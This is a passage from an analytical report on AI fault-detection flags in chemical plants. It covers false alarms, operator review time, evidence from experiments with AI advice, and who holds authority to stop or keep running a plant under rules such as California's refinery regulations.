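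Kim's tests on bearings, which are closer to the cooling pump, show how more detailed evidence can increase false alarms. For one set of bearings that had run until they failed, he gave the language models the frequencies linked to particular kinds of damage. The share of damaged bearings they missed fell from 48% to less than 1%, but the share of healthy bearings they called faulty rose from 26% to 88%. Their overall accuracy hardly changed.

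### Drift and unfamiliar conditions

A detector trained only on normal operation can flag a change of product or season as a fault. If engineers train one model on every way the plant normally runs, it may accept too much as normal. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) compares a single model with separate models for three operating modes on an extended version of the Tennessee Eastman plant. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of faults detected with the share of flags that are correct. The single model scored 0.46 and the separate models scored 0.53, both well below the perfect score of 1.

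In Japan's guidelines on AI in plant safety, the Liaison Council advises owners to collect normal data from day and night, from different seasons, and from steady and unsteady running. The model may detect faults less well where such data are scarce. Owners should retest and adjust the model after major repairs and as the equipment ages. They should also watch for changes nearby, since removing neighbouring equipment can change the monitored equipment's exposure to sun and wind.

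The guidelines don't require a particular detection rate for early signs of trouble, because owners have too few past faults to test whether a model meets it. If a model detects all five faults in a plant's records, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

In its example, the Council classes missed faults as a safety matter and false alarms as a performance matter, which suits a plant that can stop safely. But if an abrupt stop is dangerous, a false alarm that leads to one is also a safety problem, and *s*₀ measures that danger. The Council tells owners to classify each requirement by whether it concerns safety or productivity, so the owner of such a plant can and should set a safety target for false alarms.

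The Council also accepts flags based on correlations that nobody can explain, provided the user and the supplier agree and other measures keep the plant safe. An unexplained flag can be good evidence that something has changed, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon the equipment might fail, which the crew needs to know to estimate *c*.

### What field records would have to show

Measured false-alarm rates from working chemical plants are much harder to find than benchmark scores. The Liaison Council's summary of the Chiyoda and Seibu Oil system lists a requirement to keep false alarms "under certain threshold" but gives no figure. The closest public evidence comes from power generation.

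*What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) examines false alarms that many detectors shared at a nuclear power plant. Two coincided with scheduled reactor shutdowns. Another came when high river flow and a very high tide made clogging likely, and staff may have acted in time to prevent an emergency shutdown. If so, the warning was useful but was counted as a false alarm. Because the same harmless event can trigger false alarms in several models, their agreement is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems.

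The French electricity company EDF limits how many flags its experts receive. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, which checks forecasts of electricity production, not equipment, and emails experts only the highest-ranked anomalies each day. This saves the experts time, but a flag then shows only that an anomaly ranked high compared with others that day. It may be harmless if there were few others, and a real problem may go unflagged if many others ranked higher.

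To learn what share of its AI flags point to real faults, a plant would need to inspect the equipment after every flag. About 100 inspected flags would give that share to within ten percentage points. A plant with four flags a year would need 25 years to collect that many, so companies would have to pool their records. They would also need to inspect some machines the model had not flagged to learn how many faults it misses.

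These records would settle the argument about *p* but not the one about *c*, because crews repair flagged machines before anyone sees how long they would have lasted. To find out, owners could leave some flagged pumps running under close watch and measure the time to failure, using only pumps that have a working spare and whose failure would harm nobody. If most lasted for months, the case for continuing for three days would be much stronger. If many failed within a day or two, a crew with only one working cooling pump should treat even a 15% chance of a real fault as urgent.

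## How well people judge with machine advice and little time

A crew can receive an accurate flag and still decide badly, or decide well but too late.

### Review time and the default action

Let *L* be the time until the process reaches a limit, *N* the time someone takes to notice the flag, *A* the time the chosen action takes, and *M* a margin for error. The review time *R* is what remains:

*R* = *L* − *N* − *A* − *M*.

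Suppose that at 2:00 a.m. the flow of cooling water in the hypothetical plant starts to fall, and the model raises a new flag. If the trend continues, the flow will reach its trip limit in 90 minutes. The operator notices the flag after 10 minutes. The crew needs 45 minutes to cut the feed in steps to a rate at which the fire-main connection alone could cool the reactor. With a 15-minute margin, they have to start the reduction by 2:30, which leaves 20 minutes for judgement.

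If the flow falls a little faster and reaches the limit in 70 minutes, the crew has no time for review. The crew should therefore use the shortest plausible estimate of *L*.

The time available for review also depends on which action the crew would take. An eight-hour orderly shutdown is already too slow, while a two-minute emergency stop would leave 63 minutes for review. The gentlest options become unavailable first, so a crew still discussing the flag at 3:00 may not realize that only the abrupt stop is left.

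The plant therefore needs a default action to take at 2:30 if nobody has decided by then. Without one, the plant keeps running until the trip stops it abruptly at about 3:30. The crew should be able to finish the default action in time and reverse it if the flag proves false. Here the best choice is the stepwise reduction, which loses some output but doesn't leave a full, hot reactor without feed or reliable cooling. The trip stays in service in case the reduction fails. If *R* is zero or negative from the start, human review isn't possible, so engineers have to choose an automatic response in advance.

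### An experiment with AI advice

The most relevant evidence on how people use the short time available comes from one experiment by the Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and their partners, described in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024). Ninety-two volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, each handled three faults in a simulated plant that turns methanol into formaldehyde. One of four groups had paper procedures and a plain alarm list. Another had paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority. The other two had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures, and one of these also received AI advice.

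In the system described in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), a probability model predicts the state of the equipment minute by minute for the next ten minutes. It assigns a cost to each possible outcome, such as a tank explosion, and searches for the actions with the lowest expected cost. It might recommend a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second model, trained by trial and error, then selects an exact value, such as 5.6. If that value falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range.

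The two groups with screen procedures provide the test of the AI advice. These are their average times in minutes, converted from what appear to be seconds:

| Fault | First action, without and with advice | Correct adjustment, without and with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control on the methanol tank fails | 4.6 and 1.8 | 5.7 and 4.3 (not significant) |
| Nitrogen supply to the tank fails | 4.4 and 1.1 | 6.0 and 2.6 |
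| Temperature control fails, with many alarms | 3.2 and 2.0 (not significant) | 13.1 and 11.3 (not significant) |

Saving three minutes would be valuable in a 20-minute review. But the software could warn of a fault before the alarm sounded, so some of the gain may come from the earlier warning rather than better judgement. The advice made no significant difference in the hardest scenario, although a comparison of two groups of 21 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

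A faster start also didn't clearly make the plant safer. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analysed the same two groups and found that the consequences for the plant, including a shutdown and an overheated reactor, were almost the same in both.

The evidence that advice reduced workload is weaker than the abstract of Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggests. Participants rated six aspects of their workload, and only frustration was significantly lower with AI. The other five aspects and the total did not differ significantly. If the seven comparisons were independent and the advice had no effect, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one significant result.

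Body measurements provide some evidence that AI support reduces operators' mental effort. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), 41 participants wore sensors. Those with AI had significantly smaller pupils during critical alarms, which can indicate less mental effort. Pulse, temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Pupils also respond to light, and the AI group spent more time looking at a different part of the display, so effort may not be the only explanation.

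The advice may have reduced situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Participants' ratings of their own awareness didn't differ between groups, but when researchers questioned them during the scenarios and scored their answers, the AI group did significantly worse. Abbas and colleagues report an increase in awareness in their abstract, but they also find it lower with AI in their analysis.

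The two groups answered some different questions, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers asked the group without AI which alarm to check first, but asked the AI group what the software's advice was about. However, both groups had the same final question, about what would change in the plant after their action and why, and the AI group seems to have scored lower on that too. The researchers who scored the answers probably knew which participants had AI, so blind scoring of recorded answers would be more convincing.

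An earlier experiment on nuclear plant procedures gave more favourable results. Abbas and colleagues report that Hsieh and colleagues (2012) tested a support system on 32 graduate students and found that it reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. The experiment didn't measure situation awareness, so it can't show whether the students understood the plant less well.

### Trusting advice too much or too little

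Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong. The formaldehyde experiment can't measure this, because its analysis treats the software's advice as the best available action. The lower awareness scores still suggest a risk of over-reliance, since someone who can't say what an action will change is unlikely to notice that the action is wrong.

Human review can also make good advice worse. Suppose the software's recommendation is wrong with probability *e*. A reviewer catches a share *d* of the wrong recommendations but mistakenly overrules a share *o* of the right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

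*ed* > (1 − *e*)*o*.

When one recommendation in ten is wrong and the reviewer catches half of those errors, review reduces total errors only if the reviewer overrules fewer than one in 18 of the correct recommendations. Review is much more useful for an early flag with only a 15% chance of being right, because there are many more errors to catch. The errors are not equally serious, though, since dismissing one real fault may do more harm than checking a hundred pumps that have no fault.

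People may also stop using a warning system that is often wrong. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called this disuse. They argued that false alarms commonly cause it, and that designers often set alarm thresholds without considering how rare the fault is. If 15% of flags are right, about one operator in five will find that the first ten flags they see are all false, and ignoring the flags will then seem reasonable to them.

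The formaldehyde experiment didn't vary how often the AI was wrong, but participants sometimes stopped using the AI anyway. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that several participants didn't notice the advice at first. Many preferred the screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they had no time to follow a procedure. Others tried to follow both, mistook differences in wording or detail for contradictions, and gave up on the AI.

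People's stated trust in an AI may not predict whether they follow its advice. Abbas and colleagues describe a participant who followed the screen procedures instead of the AI and failed to recover the plant, but then gave the AI a high trust score. Across the experiment, people who accepted the advice more often tended to have better awareness, which is hard to explain by passive reliance alone. Perhaps those who understood the plant could also see that the advice was good.

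### Too many alarms

A serious fault often sets off many alarms at once, which engineers call an alarm flood. An operator with 20 minutes to review a flag would receive about 53 other alarms at the rate seen during Kuraray's restart.

The third scenario of the formaldehyde experiment shows how this affects attention. Participants could not fix the fault from the control room, so they had to call a supervisor, who sent someone to the equipment and told them to watch only the reactor alarm. According to Amazu and colleagues, all the participants kept responding to other alarms as well.

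Abbas and colleagues found that even with AI advice, participants still became less accurate and reported a higher workload when many alarms sounded. The advice for the reactor required frequent changes to the cooling temperature, which were hard to make while dealing with everything else.

Colouring alarms by priority is a much simpler measure. The group without colours took longer to react and opened more screens than the others, because they had to find the critical alarm by trial and error. They also rated the display much lower for telling priorities apart, which is to be expected since they didn't have the feature. A plant with a plain alarm list should probably add priority colours before it adds AI advice.

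### The cases people practise least

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the rest. Operators then spend most of their time watching and lose the skill and feel for the process that they gained by controlling it. They have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when they need that skill most. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

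AI flags can be too rare for operators to gain relevant experience. If a plant with five shift teams gets four flags on its pumps a year, each team handles one about every 15 months. If half are false, a team deals with a real fault about every two and a half years. The operator who released the interlock at Mitsui Chemicals also lacked relevant experience and judged a batch that was still reacting by what he knew of finished ones.

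Software could reduce the problem by giving operators more warning, but it could also take over the routine diagnoses they learn from. The formaldehyde experiment can't show which effect is larger, because each participant had only an hour of training and an hour of testing. To measure loss of skill, researchers would have to follow operators for years and regularly test them with the advice switched off.

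Practice on a simulator is the obvious remedy. One drill a month would give each team about 15 rehearsals for every flag it receives. Some drills should include a false flag or wrong advice, because a crew that rehearses only with correct advice only practises agreeing with it. Others should end with the default action, so that operators learn what the plant does when they run out of time.

### What the crew should see

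When the software hands the decision to the crew, the display has to let them use those 20 minutes well. For the falling water flow, it might show the following at 2:10, with invented details:

| What to show | On the display | In the formaldehyde experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Water flow is down 3% since 2:00. Pump vibration is unchanged. | The AI panel named the fault it had detected, but nobody tested this feature separately. |
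| Rival explanations | Worn pump, blocked strainer at the pump inlet, or faulty flow meter. | Not tested |
| Time left | Trip limit at about 3:30. Decide by 2:30. | The model predicted ten minutes ahead, but nobody tested a decision deadline. |
| Consequences of each option | Continue: probable trip at 3:30. Reduce: lose some output. Emergency stop: the reactor still needs cooling for hours. | Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest a "What If" display but didn't test one. |
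| Dependence on the faulty equipment | The reduction needs this pump until about 3:15. The fire-main connection worked in today's test. | Not tested |
| What would change the advice | Low pressure at the pump inlet suggests a blocked strainer. If the water leaving the coils isn't getting warmer, suspect the flow meter. | Not tested |
| Recommended action | Start reducing the feed. This begins automatically at 2:30 unless the operator cancels it. | Tested as advice, without an automatic default |

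The experiment's own software shows why rival explanations matter. It looks for readings that fit together badly. For readings *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, it calculates

conflict = log [*P*(*e*₁) × … × *P*(*e*ₙ) / *P*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ)].

The conflict measure is positive if the combination of readings is less likely than it would be if the readings were unrelated. Suppose automatic control is on 95% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 2% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 1.9% of the time. If they actually coincide only 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 19 and the conflict is positive. The software then looks for a fault that would make the combination likely.

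In the second scenario, a faulty control valve and a failed nitrogen supply could both explain the low flow. The software first identified the valve as the cause, then corrected the diagnosis after about ten seconds, when the problem persisted. A worn pump and a blocked strainer might look alike for much longer, and a display that named only the wrong one would send the technician to the wrong place.

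Disagreement between the operator and the software can be evidence of a sensor fault, a cyberattack or human error. *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict* (Wen, 2023) lists all three among the possible causes. If an operator thinks the flow is normal but the software flags it as abnormal, the operator should check the flow meter before considering whether the pump is faulty.

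All this has to fit on one screen, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues warn that too much information could hinder the operator. Participants treated the AI panel and the procedures as competing instructions, so it would probably be better to show a single procedure with the recommended step marked on it. The procedure should also give the waiting time after each step, because participants were tempted to act again at once when it was missing.

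*Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures* compared paper and on-screen procedures with 46 participants. Those with paper had slightly better situation awareness and preferred that format, so putting procedures on a screen isn't an improvement in itself.

Twice in the tests described by Amazu and colleagues, a participant pressed the emergency button by mistake because another button had the same colour. One of them only wanted to close a window on the screen. In a plant where an abrupt shutdown is dangerous, the same mistake could start an accident, so the emergency button should look different from other buttons, be placed away from them and require confirmation if the delay is safe.

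### People, software, or both

Several findings support giving software more of the work. People started to act sooner with its advice, and alarms don't distract it. It can also make frequent small adjustments that people struggle to follow. When a situation becomes too complex for the operator to follow the advice precisely, Abbas and colleagues suggest either automating the response or leaving the operator to handle it manually.

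Software might also detect when an operator is struggling. In the scenario with many alarms, a model by Abbas and colleagues used plant readings and operators' actions to predict who would fail, with a reported accuracy of 95.8%. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) also investigates whether operators' behaviour can predict correct responses to alarms. Only a few dozen people took part, so it is unclear whether such predictions hold for experienced operators. If they do, the software could call a supervisor before the review time runs out.

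Other evidence supports having a person decide. People without AI seemed to better understand what their actions would do. In the third scenario, the solution was to send someone to the equipment, which no control-room setting could replace. A person may also know things that no sensor measures, for example that a contractor worked on the strainer yesterday. The experiment didn't test whether people use such knowledge well.

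The study by Abbas and colleagues doesn't show who decides better. Its participants were mostly students, and the researchers judged those with AI partly by how far they departed from the software's advice, which assumes that the advice was right. Alhazmi's test doesn't show this either, because software made the decisions and no people took part.

The evidence lacks a comparison, on the same faults, of experienced operators alone, software alone, and operators given the software's advice, some of it wrong. Reliably detecting a drop in bad outcomes from 20% to 10% would take about 200 independent runs in each group, and the groups here had only 21 to 25 people each.

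## Who may stop the plant and who may keep it running

People who review flags need the authority to act on their judgement. High-hazard companies usually let anyone call for a stop, but require approval from someone senior to keep running with an impairment, often with the agreement of an engineer outside production. They do this because an accident can kill people, whereas an unnecessary stop normally costs only money, and because most of the pressure on the staff of a running plant is to continue.

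According to NOPSEMA, the manager of an offshore platform is "obliged and empowered" to shut down before any assessment if, in the manager's judgement, the safety case doesn't adequately provide for the added risk. Because shutting down is then a duty as well as a right, the manager may not wait for the specialists.

The first reason fails when an abrupt stop is dangerous, as it is for the reactor with the worn cooling pump. The second reason still holds, because people face pressure to keep the plant running however safely it can stop. So the rule should still favour moving the plant towards safety over keeping it running, but it shouldn't favour any particular way of doing so.

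### The demand and the route

One possible rule lets anyone on site demand that the plant be moved to a safer state. The operator in charge must respond within a fixed time and may not keep the plant running unchanged, but can choose from a prepared list of responses: reduce the load, go to a held state, shut down in an orderly way or press the emergency button.

The California Department of Industrial Relations requires refineries to let every employee, including contractors' employees, refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious harm. Every employee may also recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit, who may carry it out. The refinery must document both the recommendations and the shutdowns.

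A recommendation is weaker than a demand because the operator may decline it, and the stop-work clause doesn't require a written reason for declining. The same rule is stricter about recommendations from formal safety reviews. A refinery may reject one only by showing in writing that it rests on factual errors, is unrelated to process safety or is infeasible. Cost alone doesn't make it infeasible. A chemical plant could apply that test whenever someone declines a call to move to safety.

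The table shows how a plant that is dangerous to stop abruptly might divide the decisions. The trips act independently of everyone in it.

| Decision | Field worker | Control-room operator | Shift supervisor | Technical authority | Site manager | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a concern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a flag |
| Reduce load | May demand it | Yes | Yes | May demand it | May order it | Only in fixed steps |
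| Start an orderly shutdown | May demand it | Yes | Yes | May demand it | May order it | No |
| Press emergency shutdown | For emergencies on a posted list | For listed emergencies, or when no gentler route is left | Same as operator | Agrees the list beforehand | Approves the list beforehand | No |
| Release an interlock | No | Only with the supervisor's agreement | Agrees if the written conditions are met | Must agree to any exception | Approves exceptions | No |
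| Approve continued running | No | No | Only under a rule written in advance, until the assessment | Must agree | Approves | No |
| Silence a flag | No | May mute the sound, but the flag stays open | After a field check, until the shift ends | For longer, with a written reason | No | No |

The posted list matters most to the field worker. It might include a fire or a large release of toxic gas, where even a dangerous shutdown is better than waiting, but it would not include a noisy pump.

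Releasing an interlock requires two people because the Mitsui Chemicals operator released one alone, with no written temperature to check against. A second person might not have known about the nitrogen either, so the written conditions probably matter more than the second signature.

Silencing a flag can amount to approving continued operation without an assessment. The supervisor's permission therefore lapses at the end of the shift, and the next crew sees the flag again. The software may not withdraw its own flag on safety-critical equipment, because its score can fall while the fault remains.

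The right to refuse a task needs no such refinement, but a refusal can affect whether the plant may keep running. Suppose the plant may run only while a dedicated operator stands ready to open the fire-main connection, and that operator leaves because they think the position is unsafe. The refusal is legitimate, but it removes a compensating measure, so permission to keep running should end automatically unless someone else can safely take over at once.

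If the usual first response is a 5% cut in feed while someone checks, the plant loses little output, even if one nervous employee demands cuts as often as a production manager may fear. Twenty needless cuts a year, each lasting four hours, would lose the equivalent of four hours' full production.

A more serious worry for workers is that managers could use the choice of route to answer a call to stop with a promise to look into it. A deadline partly addresses this. If the check hasn't cleared the fault by then, the operator begins an orderly shutdown or puts the plant into a previously assessed held state. Only the people who may approve continued running can cancel either action.

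### An engineer who can refuse

In NOPSEMA's sample division of roles, any member of the workforce may initiate an assessment, but the technical authorities can't approve one. The platform manager may initiate, review, endorse and approve. The sample doesn't prohibit one manager from doing all four, so the technical authority is independent only if the company's procedure requires their endorsement for approval.

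How a company collects signatures also matters. If each of the five managers who separately approved the Torrance exemption assumed another had checked it, their five signatures gave little more assurance than one.

For the cooling pump, independence would mean that the technical authority doesn't report to the production manager and gets no bonus tied to output. They would see the vibration readings themselves instead of a summary from the person who wants to keep running. If they refuse to let the plant keep running, the site manager can appeal to someone more senior outside production, but the plant moves to a safe state in the meantime.

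Review is weakest at night, when the specialists are away. NOPSEMA wants the procedure to set out any limits that apply in their absence. One reasonable limit is that without a technical authority on the telephone, the shift supervisor may reduce, hold or shut down, but may permit full-rate running only if a rule written in advance allows it.

A reviewer who is independent of production may still judge a shutdown badly. A pump specialist may know how long a bearing will last but not what the reactor does after its feed stops. That specialist loses nothing by refusing to let the plant keep running, even if shutting down is more dangerous. When an abrupt shutdown is itself dangerous, the decision therefore needs agreement from both someone who understands the pump and someone who understands the shutdown.

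### Whether people use the right to stop

Before the Richmond fire, Chevron had a company-wide stop-work policy that gave any individual the authority and responsibility to stop work when an unsafe condition could lead to harm. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that people at the refinery had used it successfully when someone skipped a step in a procedure, wore the wrong protective equipment or worked in unsafe weather. Nobody used it to shut down the crude unit on the day of the fire.

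One employee told investigators that he had asked whether the group should stop and reconsider, because he thought the leak was higher up the pipe. The managers replied that it was an emergency and the job had to be done at once. Everyone else seemed to agree, and he gave up: "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself." Another employee recommended a shutdown, then walked away, leaving the decision to the head operator.

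The refinery had evidence of this reluctance four years earlier. In a 2008 survey of 389 operators and mechanics, 95% thought they should stop unsafe work by anyone at any time, but only 68% said they would. The share who thought stopping work could get them in trouble rose from 7% in 2008 to 12% in 2010.

Among managers and engineers, the share who would stop anyone at any time fell from 77% to 64%. The board called this statistically significant, but its test appears to have treated the 2008 answers, from only 47 people, as exact. If the test allows for chance in both surveys, a difference that large would occur about one time in nine even if nothing had changed. The rise in fear of trouble is better supported because far more people answered that question.

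These surveys also asked about unsafe work in general. Telling a colleague to put on a harness is much easier than shutting down a crude unit, so the 68% probably overstates how many would have called for a shutdown.

The board cites a larger 2010 study by the RAD Group that measured reported behaviour instead of intentions. The 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, said they stepped in for only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. They held back because they feared the other person would become angry or defensive, or doubted they could stop the work effectively.

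Fourteen operations staff entered the unit at Richmond. If each had an independent 39% chance of stopping the job, the chance that none of them would was about one in 1,000. But people in a group aren't independent, since each one's silence reassures the others, so adding witnesses to a decision may add very little protection.

The board had reached a similar conclusion after a 1999 fire killed four people at Tosco's Avon refinery in California. Tosco's management said that workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The board replied that planning the job properly would have been more effective, because a worker who stops a job may have to contradict a supervisor while contractors and equipment stand idle. It therefore ranks stop-work authority below written procedures as a protection.

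This evidence supports keeping workers' right to stop the plant, but not relying on them to use it. In the hypothetical plant, a worker who reads a vibration of 4.5 mm/s can point to the limit in the risk-acceptance record, which takes much less courage than arguing that the pump sounds wrong.

### When specialists speak and managers refuse

Years before the fire, Chevron inspectors recommended upgrading the piping. The managers who planned the maintenance stops repeatedly turned them down, and the inspectors had no formal way to appeal. CSB's recommendation R34, issued in January 2015, addressed this problem rather than the reluctance to stop work.

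R34 recommended that Chevron create an appeal route for repairs that managers had denied or deferred. The person who proposed the repair could ask their own manager for a further review, and that manager could escalate it further. Chevron would also keep an auditable log of each decision, the reason for it and the person or team responsible.

Chevron told CSB in June 2016 that its Richmond and El Segundo refineries had a database of proposed work. Staff could look up any item that managers had denied or deferred, and the person who proposed it received an email when its status changed. By June 2017 the company had upgraded the database and revised its guidance to emphasise the right to a further review. It also introduced the upgraded database at its other two American refineries. CSB closed the recommendation as acceptable on 25 September 2017.

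The agency's summary describes the system but doesn't report how many people appealed or how many appeals succeeded, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone uses the appeal route.

A plant could use the same method for AI flags. If a reliability engineer wants to stop the pump and the site manager approves keeping it running, the engineer could appeal to a more senior technical authority, and the log would record who decided and why. An appeal at Richmond could have taken weeks, but an appeal about a worn bearing has to take less than an hour, or the plant has to reduce its load while the engineer waits.

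### What the law requires

California's stop-work powers remain in place after an attempt to rewrite the refinery rule failed. The oil industry's main lobby in the state sued in 2019, and California settled in 2024 by agreeing to pursue changes. The state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board unanimously rejected those changes in September 2026, according to Gruenberg's *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant ‘safety’ plans* (2026), published in a labour newspaper that clearly favours the unions. The changes would have removed union representatives and other workers from safety reviews and weakened two other requirements. Occupational Health & Safety's *California Board Rejects Changes to Refinery Worker Safety Rules* (2026) confirms that the existing requirements on worker involvement and hazard reviews remain.

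The state's environmental agency had already amended its refinery rules after the settlement, including how workers take part in safety decisions, according to LAist's *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules*. This prompted a union-backed bill, SB 966, which would put the workers' rights into statute. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists the same three powers (to refuse, recommend and shut down), with procedures due by 1 April 2027. The industry lobby objects that the bill would override the settlement, and the governor's Department of Finance also opposes it.

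All of this applies to refineries. For chemical plants across the United States, the relevant stop-work provision is in the 2024 revision of the Risk Management Program, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs for sites that hold large amounts of listed dangerous substances. On 24 February 2026, EPA (2026) proposed amending the revision, including its provisions on employee participation. The law firm Williams Mullen notes that the proposal would rescind stop-work authority for Program 3 processes, the program's most strictly regulated class.

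*EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes this change as particularly notable for crisis prevention because the provision let front-line workers halt operations when they faced imminent hazards. Duvall, Lanham and colleagues (2026) report in *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again* that several of the duties the proposal would alter were not due to begin until May 2027, so the right could disappear before plants have to grant it. A company could still let workers halt operations under its own policy, as Chevron did, but a worker punished for doing so would have less legal protection.

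As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and interrupt it. The organisation using the system must make sure they have the competence, training and authority to do so.

Whether this applies to a chemical plant depends on what the software does. The Act's list of critical infrastructure includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production as such. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, including pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. A model that only advises an engineer about a bearing probably fits neither category, but one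 built into a certified protective device could be high-risk.

Even where the duty applies, the power to interrupt covers the AI system, not the chemical process. Switching off the model leaves the pump turning and the reactor hot, so the Act doesn't determine who may stop the plant.

### Answering for a wrong decision

An operator can make a mistake by overriding a true flag or by following a false one. Neither NOPSEMA's guidance nor California's refinery rule covers how operators respond to AI flags, so a plant has to decide in advance how it will treat each mistake. Otherwise operators will guess, and their guesses will affect how they run the plant.

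Let *b*₁ be the personal cost to the operator of overriding a true flag, and *b*₂ the personal cost of acting on a false one. An operator who wanted only to avoid blame would act on the flag when its chance *p* of being right satisfies

*p* > *b*₂ / (*b*₁ + *b*₂).

If the operator would be blamed 19 times as heavily for overriding a true flag as for stopping on a false one, this threshold is 5%. They would then press the emergency button on a flag with a 15% chance of being right, although in the earlier example an abrupt stop is the safer choice only above 20%. If they would be blamed equally for both mistakes, the threshold is 50%, and they wouldn't begin even an orderly shutdown at 48%, although 2% is enough to justify one. Blame can therefore lead the same person to choose the wrong kind of stop or not to stop at all.

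A fairer review would judge the decision by what the operator could have known at the time. If the operator had the authority to make it and carried out the checks that the procedure required, as far as time allowed, they shouldn't face discipline, whether or not the flag proved right. The review shouldn't treat disagreeing with the software as misconduct or accept its recommendation as a complete defence.

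The Mitsui Chemicals operator would fail this test because he didn't follow the procedure for releasing the interlock. But people who weren't in the control room that night had created most of the conditions for his mistake, such as the incomplete main screen.

When an AI flags a fault, people have already made even more of the decision by choosing the threshold, deciding who receives the flag and setting the number of operators on the shift. California's rule gives the refinery manager the authority and responsibility for complying with it, which is a sensible model for these choices. The technical authority should answer for the quality of their agreement, and the supplier for its claims about the model's accuracy.

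California's governor signed A.B. 2321 on 30 September 2026. Geis and Tynan (2026), in *Navigating Criminal Liability Under Calif. Worker Safety Law*, expect the law to expose employers to more and earlier criminal investigations. This gives companies a reason to take flags seriously, but it could also make staff reluctant to write down doubts, because investigators might read them. A company that wants honest records has to protect people who record a concern that turns out to be wrong.

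### Signs that the authority is real

A written policy is weak evidence that workers can demand a move to safety in practice, since Chevron had one. Records of actual demands are better evidence. For each demand, a plant could record who made it, how long the operator took to respond, which route to safety the operator chose and whether the concern was justified. If a site has dozens of AI flags a year and no demands from field workers, its managers should suspect that people are keeping quiet.

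If the technical authority has agreed to all of the last 100 requests to keep the plant running, their true refusal rate is probably below 3%. That could mean the requests were good or that the agreement is a formality. An auditor could find out by slipping in a few practice assessments with a serious flaw, such as a compensating measure that depends on equipment already out of service, and counting how many the technical authority rejects.

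Simulator drills can test how a crew responds when, for example, a supervisor tells the operators to keep running after the pump has passed its vibration limit. The drill succeeds only if someone objects and the operator then picks a route that is safe for a full reactor. Going straight to the emergency button would count as a failure. If crews succeed in all 20 of 20 drills, the true success rate is at least 86%, at 95% confidence, although people may be braver in an exercise than when real production is at stake.

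Surveys are still useful if they ask what people did the last time they saw something unsafe instead of what they would do. The most convincing evidence would come from following people who demanded a move to safety and turned out to be wrong. If their shifts, pay and promotions over the next few years match those of similar colleagues, other workers have good reason to believe they can demand one without hurting their careers.
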